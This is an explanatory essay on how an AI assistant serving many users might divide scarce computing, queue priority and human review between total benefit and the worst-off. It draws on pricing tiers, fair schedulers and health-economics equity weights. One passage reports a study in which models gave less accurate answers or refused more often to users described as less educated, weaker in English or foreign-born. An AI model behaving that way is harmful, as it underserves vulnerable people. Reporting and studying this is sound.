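# How an AI assistant serving many people should divide scarce help between total benefit and the worst-off

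## What does an assistant that serves many people have to ration?

An AI assistant that serves many people has a limited amount of help to give, because its operator pays for a limited number of processors and staff. When requests exceed that capacity, some users wait, get a quicker and less careful answer, or never reach a human being. This raises the question of how much help should go to the people who would gain most from it and how much to the people who are worst off. Philosophers call such questions distributive justice. Health services, transplant registries and housing offices have worked out practical answers over several decades, but the question is much newer for AI assistants.

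Suppose a charity runs its advice line on debt, housing and benefits through an AI assistant, and 1,000 people write in on an ordinary Monday. The service could give about 300 of them full care, which means reading the tenancy agreement, checking the answer against the current rules, and passing hard cases to one of four human advisers. These figures are hypothetical, but the pressure on advice services is real. At CPAG's *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*, an event for advice workers, a speaker described growing demand, falling budgets, and AI use that had doubled within a year.

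Computing time is one thing that runs short on that Monday. A model usually answers better when it works on a problem for longer. The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which covers two public pilots of an assistant for the government's website, reports that the latest models are more powerful but slower than earlier ones. The team put accuracy first and accepted an average of 10.7 seconds an answer, although users were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers. On a busy system, time spent on one request also delays those behind it, so an early place in the queue is scarce too. An early place matters much more to somebody who expects the bailiffs tomorrow than to somebody planning for the spring.

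Checking is also scarce. A second model or a human reader can review an answer before it goes out. Citizens Advice, a British network of advice charities, has an AI tool for its advisers called Caddy. Under the rules that Stanford Law School lists, a supervisor must review every AI-generated response, and clients always speak to a human. With rules like these, the supervisors' hours limit how many responses the service can give, however cheap computing gets. Some people also need a human to take over their case. In the pilots of GOV.UK Chat, users asked for an adviser who could see their personal records, which the service could not yet offer.

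*Effort* can stand for all of these, meaning whatever the assistant can give one user only by giving others less. This excludes a good deal of help. For example, sending a standard page on eviction notices to all 1,000 people uses almost no resources, so nobody has to ration the page.

Human time is often the scarcest resource. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, is close to the imagined advice line. In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how software assigns each incoming message an intent and a priority, then either sends automated guidance or passes the message to clinical staff, who answer high-priority cases within a minute. At the time of that study, about 86% of messages got the automated reply. Later figures in Hamilton's *AI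 Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* show 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, with AI answering about 70% and about a dozen nurses handling the rest. With twelve nurses, that is 250 to 300 questions each per day, or less than two minutes per question over an eight-hour shift without a break. The daily count had passed 15,000 by the time of the project's entry in an innovation competition, MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*.

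So the accuracy of the sorting matters a lot. Jacaranda's director of technology told Hamilton that the model gets a question's type and urgency right 90 to 93% of the time, which leaves roughly 700 to 1,200 questions a day with a wrong label. Most of those errors may be harmless, but some will put an emergency behind a question about vitamins.

### A choice without a rule

Even if an operator never writes down a rule for dividing help, the help will still go to some people rather than others. If the assistant answers requests in order of arrival, it favours people who write early. If it spends the same two seconds of computing on every request, it answers simple questions correctly but gets complicated ones wrong.

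Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that accuracy is scarce, because a model of limited capacity cannot be right for everyone. Choosing one model over another therefore determines who gets correct answers. Developers commonly train a model to be right as often as possible. The paper defines social welfare as an average of each person's benefit multiplied by a weight, *w*. Maximizing accuracy is then a special case which assumes that a correct answer is worth the same to every user and that every user has a weight of 1. Developers who tune an assistant this way count a right answer about a parking fine and a right answer about an eviction as equal successes. Perhaps that is defensible, but it is a choice about how to distribute help among users.

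Rules that an operator does write down can also have effects that nobody chose. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, modelled the allocation of housing using shelter counts from a large North American city. One rule served every family before any single adult. Another gave families a weight of 0.7 and single adults 0.3, so that both groups got a share. Neither rule mentions refugees. But when there was housing for only 5% of the shelter population, the strict ranking gave refugees a 5.5% chance of a home and everyone else 4.4%, because a larger proportion of the refugees were in families. An official sees a gap of about one percentage point, but to a non-refugee waiting for housing, refugees appear to have a 26% better chance. Weighted shares reduced this relative gap to 13%. Under strict ranking, the relative gap was widest when housing was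 scarcest.

Lotteries and first come, first served avoid ranking people, and Moon and Guha grant that they have a claim to procedural fairness. But a lottery may be hard to defend, ethically or politically, when some of the people waiting are in far greater difficulty than others.

More computing power would relieve only part of the shortage. *Sam Altman* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive imagined spending ten gigawatts of computing power either on curing cancer or on tutoring every student on earth. With limited computing, Altman wrote, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", and since nobody wants to make that choice, he argued for building more. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports an 80% price cut on one model in a single announcement, and at that rate it makes little sense to agonise over a few seconds of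 computing for a simple question. But the same document still treats how much intelligence a task needs, how quickly and at what cost, as a case-by-case decision. Cheaper computing also adds no nurses to the helpdesk in Kenya, and it could make their shortage worse if quick first answers bring in more questions.

### Three settings

Who can reasonably complain about the division depends a good deal on who runs the assistant, and for what.

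A company's general chatbot serves almost anyone who signs up. OpenAI says its models have more than one billion active users. Their requests range from jokes to help with chest pains, and the company usually knows little about how any given user is faring in life. It can also sell extra effort to those who want it, for example by charging double for up to 2.5 times the speed.

Some public bodies and charities deploy an assistant for a purpose they have already declared, often to serve people who have no other source of help. Examples include PROMPTS, GOV.UK Chat and America.gov, the US government's assistant, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). America.gov only gave information when it launched in September 2026, but the plan is to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. After that, a delay or a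 mistake could stop somebody from receiving a payment.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to hold such assistants to a stricter standard. The political philosopher John Rawls applied principles of distributive justice to a society's main institutions because they shape people's life chances so deeply, and left people relatively free elsewhere. Gabriel argues that once AI helps to run those institutions, the principles apply to the AI too. The operator must then justify the system to the public on grounds that people with very different outlooks could accept, rather than by purely private goals, and should pay particular attention to how it affects the worst-off.

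This does not cleanly separate companies from governments, though, since Gabriel's examples include lending, insurance and job-search engines, much of which is private business. It is debatable whether a chatbot with a billion users affects people's life chances to a comparable degree. It probably doesn't for most of what people ask it, but the case is stronger for legal or medical questions from people who cannot pay a professional.

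Some systems, such as SAHELI, choose which people human staff will contact, rather than answering requests. SAHELI is used by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of them stop listening after a while, but a live call from a health worker can bring them back. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time and that ARMMAN has staff for 1,000 live calls a week. At that rate, calling each mother once would take nearly four years.

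Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, explain how SAHELI draws up the weekly list. It counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. From her records a model predicts how likely she is to become or stay engaged with a call and without one. The system then works out how large a bonus for *not* calling her would make calling and not calling equally attractive. The larger that bonus has to be, the more a call would achieve, and the mothers with the highest figures get the calls. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, this method cut the loss of engagement by 32% compared with no calls at all. Calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5.2%, too little to tell apart from chance. (The direct comparison between the two methods fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

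That is a strong argument for choosing with care, but the scoring reflects a choice of one particular aim. Each engaged mother adds 1 to the score and each disengaged mother adds 0, whoever she is. Around 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line, so the programme as a whole reaches very poor people, but the list gives no extra weight to the poorest or the sickest among them. A mother whom a call would probably not bring back moves down the list, and she will not know this because she never asked for anything.

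### Terms from health care

Health care is the natural comparison because health services have had to publish and defend how they weigh one patient's gain against another's. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends treatments for the National Health Service to fund. According to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, NICE's decision against routine use of the breast cancer drug Enhertu led to debate about how much its weighting for severity had affected the result. That debate was possible because NICE had published the weighting.

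*Efficiency* here means the largest total benefit from a fixed amount of effort. Economists often use the word in a weaker sense, as Rosenfeld and Xu do, for any outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Many very unequal divisions are efficient in that weaker sense.

Adding up benefits takes a unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which NICE's *Glossary* equates with one year of life in perfect health. A year in worse health counts for less, according to a quality score that normally runs from 0 to 1:

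2 years × 0.5 quality = 1 QALY

POST gives the example of an imaginary patient, Helen. Untreated, she would live three years at a quality of 0.61, or 1.83 QALYs. With treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, so the treatment gains her 3.02 QALYs.

The money for Helen's treatment comes from a fixed budget, so its *opportunity cost* is the benefit that other people lose because it went to her. These people are usually anonymous, but economists can estimate how much they lose. From 2009 NICE applied a special rule for drugs that extended life near its end. *NICE's new methods* cites estimates that drugs approved under the rule between 2009 and 2011 gave late-stage cancer patients 12,401 QALYs a year and deprived other patients of between 18,330 and 27,496. That trade is even only if a QALY for the cancer patients is worth roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times a QALY for anyone else.

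A multiplier of that sort is called an *equity weight*. Each person's gain is multiplied by their weight before the gains are added up, so that gains to the worse-off count for more. The default weight is 1 for everybody, which health economists express as "a QALY is a QALY". *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations* notes that objectors have called this principle ageist and unfair to people at the end of life. NICE adopts the same principle except in specific circumstances, including severe illness. If Helen's condition fell in the most severe class, her 3.02 QALYs would count as 5.13. *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* sets out an alternative that replaces separate weights for separate groups with a single parameter for how much one cares about reducing inequality compared with raising the total.

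The *worst-off* are the people with the lowest level of whatever is being compared, so who they are depends on the measure. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* confines severity to health, leaving out how a person's life is going in general. By that measure, a millionaire with advanced cancer is worse off than a healthy person who sleeps in a car. An advice service might compare people's incomes, their health, or the seriousness of the problems they bring, and a different person would be worst-off under each measure.

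*Need* is the most ambiguous of these words. As *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* points out, some writers use it to mean how badly off a person is, and others how much that person could benefit. A third reading combines the two. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* takes the combined view and explains why the two parts must stay distinct. A very ill patient and a fairly healthy one may stand to gain the same amount, perhaps because no better treatment exists for the first, yet the very ill patient surely has the greater need. Writers have not settled how much of one part should make up for a lack of the other, so an instruction to "help those in need" doesn't tell an assistant how to weigh them.

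### Ana, Ben and Cal

Three people are waiting for the advice line, and the assistant has one spare unit of effort, which it can give to only one of them. Each person has a level, a score for how well off they are now (higher is better), and would gain a certain amount from the help.

| | Level now | Gain from the spare unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 70 | 1.6 |
| Cal | 20 | 0.2 |

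Ben would gain most, Cal is worst off, and Ana lies between them on both counts.

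## How do AI services divide effort among users today?

Most commercial AI services would give the spare unit of effort to whichever of Ana, Ben and Cal had the most expensive subscription. These services have no information about how well off the three are, and very little about how much each would gain. Engineers have also built or proposed systems that share computing power equally, speed up the slowest requests, or direct computing power to where it makes answers more accurate.

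### Payment

Since August 2026, free ChatGPT users have been able to send unlimited text messages, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, answers all of them. Free users can ask for more thinking on a hard question, but Luna does that thinking too, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A Plus subscription costs $20 a month and gives access to stronger models. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* also promises subscribers faster replies and priority access at busy times. The strongest model in the chat requires a more expensive plan, such as Pro at $100 or $200 a month. Even the $200 plan has a weekly limit, after which ChatGPT switches the subscriber to a weaker model.

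OpenAI now limits free users mainly by model quality. Someone with a complicated eviction problem can ask fifty times but will get the small model every time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, file uploads still have a separate limit, which matters if the answer depends on a tenancy agreement.

Anthropic has rationed how much people can use Claude. In September 2025, its *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* promised subscribers at least five times the free allowance per session at peak hours. A few months later, *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* offered up to 20 times the Pro allowance for $200 a month. Multiplied, these figures mean the top plan allowed at least 100 times as much use at peak hours as the free one. Anthropic described some of its limits as a way to "ensure fair access to all users", but that can only mean fairness among people on the same plan.

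Developers who build their own services on these models pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They can also pay for speed. Google's *Priority inference* gives these terms:

| Tier | Price | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 75–100% above standard | Seconds |
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes |
| Flex | Half price | 1 to 15 minutes (target) |
| Batch | Half price | Up to 24 hours |

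Google runs Flex requests on spare capacity that it can take away when demand rises, but it protects Priority requests. OpenAI has a similar range of tiers, and in September 2026 its *Pricing* listed a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at $25 in the slow tiers, $50 in the standard tier and $100 in the fast tier. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, Anthropic still serves its Priority Tier before all other requests but no longer sells new commitments to it.

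These tiers rank customers by payment, but a customer can still rank the people it serves by need. For a charity's advice line, the customer is the charity. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* explains that a customer can choose the tier for each request, so the charity could send eviction cases to the fast tier and questions about next spring to a slow one. At Astra's prices, one fast answer costs as much as four slow answers of the same length.

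### Bidding for a place in the queue

With only a few tiers, customers can't pay slightly more for a slightly earlier place. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction instead. Each user bids what moving a request from the back of the current batch to the front would be worth to them. The paper assumes that each place gained adds an equal share of that value.

Suppose Ben bids £4, Ana £2 and Cal 50p. In a queue of three, first place is worth the whole bid, second place half of it and last place nothing. The auction serves Ben first, then Ana, then Cal, because that order gives the largest total:

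£4 × 1 + £2 × 0.5 + £0.50 × 0 = £5

Each user then pays for the delay their bid causes the others. Ben's bid pushes Ana and Cal back one place each, which costs Ana £1 and Cal 25p, so Ben pays £1.25. Ana pays 25p for delaying Cal. Cal pays nothing and waits longest. Under this payment rule, which economists call Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, nobody can do better in a single round by bidding more or less than an earlier place is worth to them.

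Many requests begin with the same text, such as a charity's standing instructions to its assistant, and a server saves work by processing those requests one after another. The auction therefore keeps such requests together and orders the groups by average bid, so a high bidder in a group of low bidders may still wait. In the tests, users got about a fifth less value this way than if requests had been ordered by bids alone, but ordering by bids alone made the average wait for the first word up to 12 times longer.

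Harris and colleagues compared their auction with a schedule that kept the same groups but ignored bids. The auction raised welfare by 12% to 18.6% when bids were randomly generated, and by up to 100% when they followed a pattern. In the most favourable test, only one group of related requests had bids above zero.

*Welfare* here means the total that users are willing to pay for the places they get. A 100% gain would be expected if the only bidders moved from the middle of the queue, on average, to the front, because a middle place is worth half a bid and a front place is worth a whole one. The people they overtook had bid nothing, so their extra waiting subtracted nothing from the total. The auction changed who had to wait, but the average wait hardly changed in these tests.

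That is a serious problem for Cal, who may be able to spare only 50p on the day before the bailiffs come, while Ben bids £4 out of impatience. Ben's claim would still count as eight times as strong in the auction. How much people will pay depends on how much they need an answer and how much money they have, and nobody can tell from a bid which of the two explains it.

Budgets make this worse over time. The same paper describes a program that bids on a user's behalf and lowers all of that user's bids when money is running out too quickly. A user with a tight budget then bids less than a faster answer is worth to them. In a simulation, automated bidding reduced welfare by about 10% on average, even on the paper's own measure. (Whether a provider should sell priority at all is a separate question.)

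### Equal shares

If a service answers requests in order of arrival, one client can fill the queue by sending thousands at once. A fixed limit on requests per minute prevents this but leaves processors idle at quiet times. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed a better rule, the Virtual Token Counter. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scheduler keeps a running total of the tokens each client has used and next serves the client with the lowest total. This rule measures benefit by the amount of text processed and treats a token as worth the same to every client.

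A client is usually an account, so a charity with 1,000 people behind its account would get the same share as one hobbyist. A weighted version of the counter can give the charity a larger share, but somebody has to choose the weight.

Equal tokens can also mean unequal service, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. Wei and colleagues count each token of output as four tokens of input, then reduce the charge for requests that take a long time:

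charge = (input + 4 × output) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × time)

With no delay, the charge for a request with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens would be 1,300. If waiting and processing take 10 seconds, the charge falls to 650 (assuming the formula uses seconds), and the client's next turn comes sooner. Equinox combines this charge with a second score for how intensively each client's requests use the hardware, and serves the client with the lowest combined score.

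Equinox processed up to 1.3 times as many tokens per second as the older Virtual Token Counter. Equinox is also meant to be fair and includes other engineering improvements, so the difference doesn't measure how much output is lost by treating users equally.

Yao and Zhou (2026) give another estimate in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling*. Servers process requests in batches, and each step takes roughly as long as the largest request in the batch needs, so a short request is slowed down when it is batched with a very long one. Yao and Zhou's method puts requests in the same batch only if they have made similar progress. They prove that it always reaches at least three-quarters of the output of the best schedule that obeys this limit, but the proof doesn't measure how much output is lost because of the limit itself. They make clear that they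 are not concerned with equity between people.

It is therefore uncertain how much equal shares reduce the total text a service can process. The reduction may well be modest, since the newer fair schedulers often process more text than the older methods they replace.

A more worrying weakness is that equal shares over an hour can still leave individual users with long waits. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, ran one light client alongside one very demanding client. The light client waited 3.2 seconds for the first word under their scheduler. It waited 28 times as long, or about a minute and a half, under the Virtual Token Counter, and 66 times as long on an ordinary server with no fairness rule.

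Their scheduler works out when each token would arrive if the client had a fair share of the hardware to itself. It guarantees delivery within a fixed time after that, however much other clients demand, but only for clients who stay within their fair share. This limit is a sensible defence against somebody who floods the system, but it gives less protection to a client whose cases really do require more computing, for example because the tenants' files are hundreds of pages long.

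### Help for the slowest requests

A scheduler can also ignore past use and look for whichever requests are getting the worst service now. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *eFAIR*, do this under a fixed hourly budget of electricity. They score each request as follows:

*q* = *T* ÷ (*w* × *B*)

*T* is the request's actual speed in output tokens per second, counting the time it spends waiting. *B* is the speed it would reach if it had the machine to itself. *w* is its *entitlement*, a weight for how fast the service is supposed to be. Suppose three requests each get 20 tokens per second. The first has an entitlement of 1 and could have run at 100 on its own, so its score is 0.20. The other two could have run at 50. The one with an entitlement of 1 scores 0.40, and the one with an entitlement of 1.5 scores 0.27 because it was supposed to get more.

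The aim is to raise the lowest score as far as possible, then the next lowest without reducing the first, and so on. This rule is called leximin, and philosophers also discuss it as a way to divide benefits among people. Finding the perfect schedule would require knowing which requests will arrive later in the hour, so eFAIR uses an approximation. It holds back electricity for expected requests and runs the processors faster for requests with higher entitlements.

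In tests on two types of processor, eFAIR raised the tenth percentile of scores by 28% to 31% over the best alternative that kept to the electricity budget. That is a large improvement for poorly served requests. But 90% of requests score above the tenth percentile, so the slowest request, which leximin puts first, may not have improved at all.

eFAIR treats the worst-served requests as the worst-off, but the people who sent them may not be badly off. If Ben's holiday itinerary scores 0.20 and Cal's eviction case scores 0.40, the help goes to Ben's itinerary because its score is lower. eFAIR also does nothing about wrong answers that arrive on time.

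An operator could change this by setting the entitlement according to how serious the problem is. Cal's case would need an entitlement above 2 to move ahead of Ben's itinerary, because 0.40 ÷ 2 = 0.20. The entitlement resembles an equity weight, but it changes how badly served a request appears to be rather than how much a gain counts. An operator could just as easily base it on what the customer paid.

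### Spending where accuracy rises most

All the rules so far decide how soon or how fast a model works on a request. A provider can also decide how hard the model works on it. One simple method is to have the model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, ask how many attempts each question should get when the average number is limited. In words, they want to:

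maximise average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ budget

The budget links all the questions, since an extra attempt at one leaves less for the others. They separate the questions by putting a price on computing, written λ (lambda). For each question the system then picks the number of attempts with the highest value of

accuracy − λ × cost

If the total compute used is over the budget, λ goes up and some questions lose attempts. If compute is left over, λ comes down. A computer can find the right λ quickly by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

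In an invented example, three questions can each get either one attempt or eight. At 0.02 per attempt, the seven extra attempts on a question cost 0.14.

| Question | Accuracy with 1 attempt | Accuracy with 8 | Gain | Extra attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | No |
| Middling | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Very hard | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | No |

Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern with real questions. Easy and nearly impossible questions got one attempt each, and those in between got the most.

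With a budget of three attempts per question, the method raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V3, on competition mathematics to 57.5%, from 51.7% when every question got the same number of attempts. This comparison slightly favors the method, because uniform allocation could use only one, two, four, eight or 16 attempts per question and so used two of the three available. Random allocation used almost the whole budget and reached 53.4%. The method's advantage over random allocation was about four percentage points, which is still substantial for the same computing budget.

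This method is the closest of these to efficiency, since its goal is the largest total number of correct answers, with each one weighted equally. It would give the spare unit of effort to Ben if the gains in the table of Ana, Ben and Cal were gains in accuracy.

People with easy questions lose almost nothing under this rule, because one attempt is usually enough. People with very hard questions get one attempt and, most likely, a wrong answer, but they lose little compared with equal shares because more attempts would rarely have helped. An equity weight would do little for them either. In the example, the gain of 0.01 on the very hard question would need more than 14 times the weight to justify giving up a gain of 0.14. These people may need a different kind of effort. A housing adviser might take ten minutes to answer a question that the model still gets wrong after eight attempts, but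 a budget that covers only computing leaves out that option.

### Worse answers for some users

When a service is running, nobody knows in advance how much extra attempts would improve an answer's accuracy. Zhai and colleagues trained a small program to guess this from 16 features, including the question's length, its number of sentences, whether it contains fractions, and how uncertain the model is after one quick draft. On mathematics problems, the guesses matched the ideal allocation at least 91% of the time.

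That probably would not carry over to an advice line. Mathematics problems are written in tidy, standard prose, but a tenant writing in a second language might describe a complicated dispute in one short, confused sentence, which such a program could classify as easy. The tenant would then get less computing than a fluent writer with the same problem, though nobody intended it. Equal shares of tokens have a related flaw. The same sentence takes more tokens in many languages than in English, so an equal share covers less conversation for people who use those languages.

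Some users may get worse answers even when a service spends the same effort on everyone. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three leading models of the time identical test questions, with short descriptions of the person asking that varied in education, command of English and country of origin. The models tended to answer less accurately, or refuse more often, when the description suggested less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States.

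The descriptions were invented, and providers have since replaced those models, so the size of the effect today could be quite different. But none of the schedulers described above would detect it. They record how many tokens a user received and how quickly, so they count a refusal or a wrong answer the same way as a useful one. To find out whether its assistant serves some groups worse, an operator would have to check the answers, which uses scarce checking time that its users also need.

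## Which rules trade total benefit against help for the worst-off, and what supports each?

Ben would gain 1.6 points from the spare unit of effort, Ana 1.0 and Cal 0.2. But Ben is already the best off, at level 70, while Ana is at 40 and Cal at 20. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choices like this. In the formulas below, *h* is a person's level and *n* is the number of people.

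The choice is only difficult if gaining a point benefits each person equally. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit assumes that someone who rises from 99 to 100 benefits exactly as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Money is different because an extra £10 usually does more for a poor tenant than for a rich one, so anyone who only wants to maximise total benefit already has a reason to give it to the poor tenant. People disagree about whether benefits to the worse-off should also count for more, even when those benefits are smaller.

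### The largest sum

The utilitarian rule is to make the sum of everyone's levels as large as possible:

maximise *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

Under this rule Ben gets the unit. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it, which he restated in a review of Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Harsanyi does not count a rich man's preference for capitalism as a moral judgement if the man holds it because he does well out of the system. It becomes one if he chooses as though he had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's place. A rational person in that position would pick the arrangement with the highest expected level, which is the average. For a fixed group of people, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest sum.

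Someone with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Cal would expect to gain 0.53 points if the unit goes to Ben, 0.33 if it goes to Ana and 0.07 if it goes to Cal. So even Cal would have agreed to give Ben the unit before knowing who was who.

Rawls similarly imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, talents or luck, but he thought they would reject the sum. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he traces the sum's appeal to a false analogy. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both. Utilitarians apply that reasoning to a whole society, where one person bears the loss and another gets the gain. Ben's 1.6 points, for example, don't benefit Cal. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction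 between persons".

Rawls also thought that this kind of trade treats the losers merely as means to other people's ends. Harsanyi answered that refusing somebody a resource they never owned is not using them, and that if it were, sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial one would be a worse case of it. That is a fair reply about means and ends, but Cal can still raise Rawls's original point and ask why somebody else's gain should make up for getting nothing.

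Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about what utility measures. Harsanyi inferred people's utilities from the risks they were willing to take. If somebody pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he would infer that the $1,000 matters to them at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Rawls objected that this measures a taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that it measures how much people care about the things they gamble for.

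If the levels of Ana, Ben and Cal measured income or health instead of utility in Harsanyi's sense, most people who might turn out to be any of the three would give up something to insure against being Cal. His equal-chance argument would then support extra weight for the worse-off. The argument supports the plain sum only when the scores already reflect how much each outcome matters to the person, which an advice line's scores for the seriousness of a problem probably don't do.

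### Priority for the worse-off

Parfit starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child a lot, while moving to the city would help the disabled child less. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, even though the benefit would be smaller. Parfit asks what could explain that judgement.

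One explanation is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit's main difficulty with this view is the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if all the sighted lost their eyes, even though no blind person would gain. Similarly, an assistant could close the gap between Ben and Cal by giving Ben worse answers. Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem because, as Rosenfeld and Xu note, fairness constraints can make benefits equal but cannot express total benefit.

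Most egalitarians care about things besides equality, so they can say that levelling down would be worse overall. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but he denies that anyone should bring it about. Parfit (2012) later replied that this is not enough, because a theory can give the right overall verdict and still be implausible about which facts make an outcome better.

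Egalitarians can also avoid this problem by objecting only to unfair treatment. On this view, a public body that hands out a resource owes people equal shares unless it has a reason to do otherwise, but an unequal outcome is not bad in itself. This fits an assistant quite well, since somebody decides how to divide its effort. But it gives no reason to make up for disadvantages people had before contacting the service.

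Parfit's alternative is the *Priority View*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. In the same way, a gain to Cal matters more because Cal is at 20, and it would matter just as much if Ben did not exist. Since the gap between people has no importance of its own, levelling down achieves nothing. As a formula:

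maximise *v*(*h*₁) + *v*(*h*₂) + … + *v*(*h*ₙ)

Here *v* always rises with a person's level, but more and more slowly. Every gain counts, and a large enough gain to Ben can outweigh a small one to Cal.

Anyone applying a rule that favours the worse off has to decide what "worse off" covers. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives from people who are worse off at the moment. A retired surgeon who faces eviction tomorrow may be worse off today than a long-term unemployed man, but much better off over a lifetime. Parfit mostly sets this problem aside by assuming that the two measures agree. Nagel and Rawls both favoured comparing whole lives, but an advice line rarely has the information to do so.

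In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that the Priority View goes wrong when only one person is involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dina has an even chance of ending up at level 20 or level 70, and her adviser can prepare only one kind of help in advance. One kind adds 2 points if things go badly, and the other adds 5 points if things go well. The second has the higher expected gain, 2.5 points against 1, so Dina would choose it for herself. But if, under the Priority View, a point at level 20 counts 3.5 times as much as a point at level 70, the 2 points count as 7 against 5. The adviser must then choose the help with the lower expected gain for Dina, even though nobody else benefits from that choice.

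If one client were at 20 and another at 70, the extra weight would be much easier to defend, because the client at 20 could complain about losing out to someone better off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the strength of a person's claim depends partly on how they fare compared with others competing for the same help.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, rejects their argument. A defender of the priority view can say that an adviser may reasonably protect a client against the worst outcome, even if this somewhat lowers her expected gain. That is plausible if the worst outcome is losing her home, but less so if it is a late refund. Otsuka has since found a case that seems to favour priority over equality, and O'Brien (2026) gives an egalitarian response in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*.

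This dispute makes little difference to how an assistant should divide effort among users. Users are always competing with each other, so both views give the worse-off extra weight. The views differ on what an assistant should do for a single user, such as whether to spend the available effort guarding against an unlikely disaster.

### Atkinson's formula

Parfit admitted that his view doesn't fix how much priority the worse-off should have, and that people must use their judgement. The economist Anthony Atkinson had already found a way to express that judgement as a single number, in work on income inequality from 1970. The number is ε (epsilon), or *inequality aversion*. A small gain to somebody at level *h* gets this weight:

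weight = 1 ÷ *h*^ε

For any two people, the worse-off person's weight relative to the better-off person's is therefore:

weight ratio = (better-off level ÷ worse-off level)^ε

When ε is 0, everybody has the same weight and the rule is the plain sum. When ε is 1, a person at half another person's level gets twice that person's weight, and when ε is 2, four times the weight.

Two people have equal claims when the weight ratio exactly offsets the difference in their gains. That gives the value of ε at which the unit should pass from one to the other:

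| Pair | Level ratio | Gain ratio | Equal claims when | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Ana | 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 | 1.6 ÷ 1.0 = 1.6 | 1.75^ε = 1.6 | 0.84 |
| Ben and Cal | 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5 | 1.6 ÷ 0.2 = 8 | 3.5^ε = 8 | 1.66 |
| Ana and Cal | 40 ÷ 20 = 2 | 1.0 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 2^ε = 5 | 2.32 |

Ben comes first when ε is below about 0.84, Ana from there to about 2.32, and Cal above that. Cal overtakes Ben at 1.66, but by then Ana is ahead of both. With Ben's weight set to 1, the weighted gains are:

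| ε | Ben | Ana | Cal | Who gets the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Ben |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 0.37 | Ben |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 0.70 | Ana |
| 2 | 1.60 | 3.06 | 2.45 | Ana |
| 3 | 1.60 | 5.36 | 8.58 | Cal |

(These figures treat the gains as very small. Ana's weight falls slightly as her level rises from 40 to 41, so an exact calculation puts the second switch at about 2.30.)

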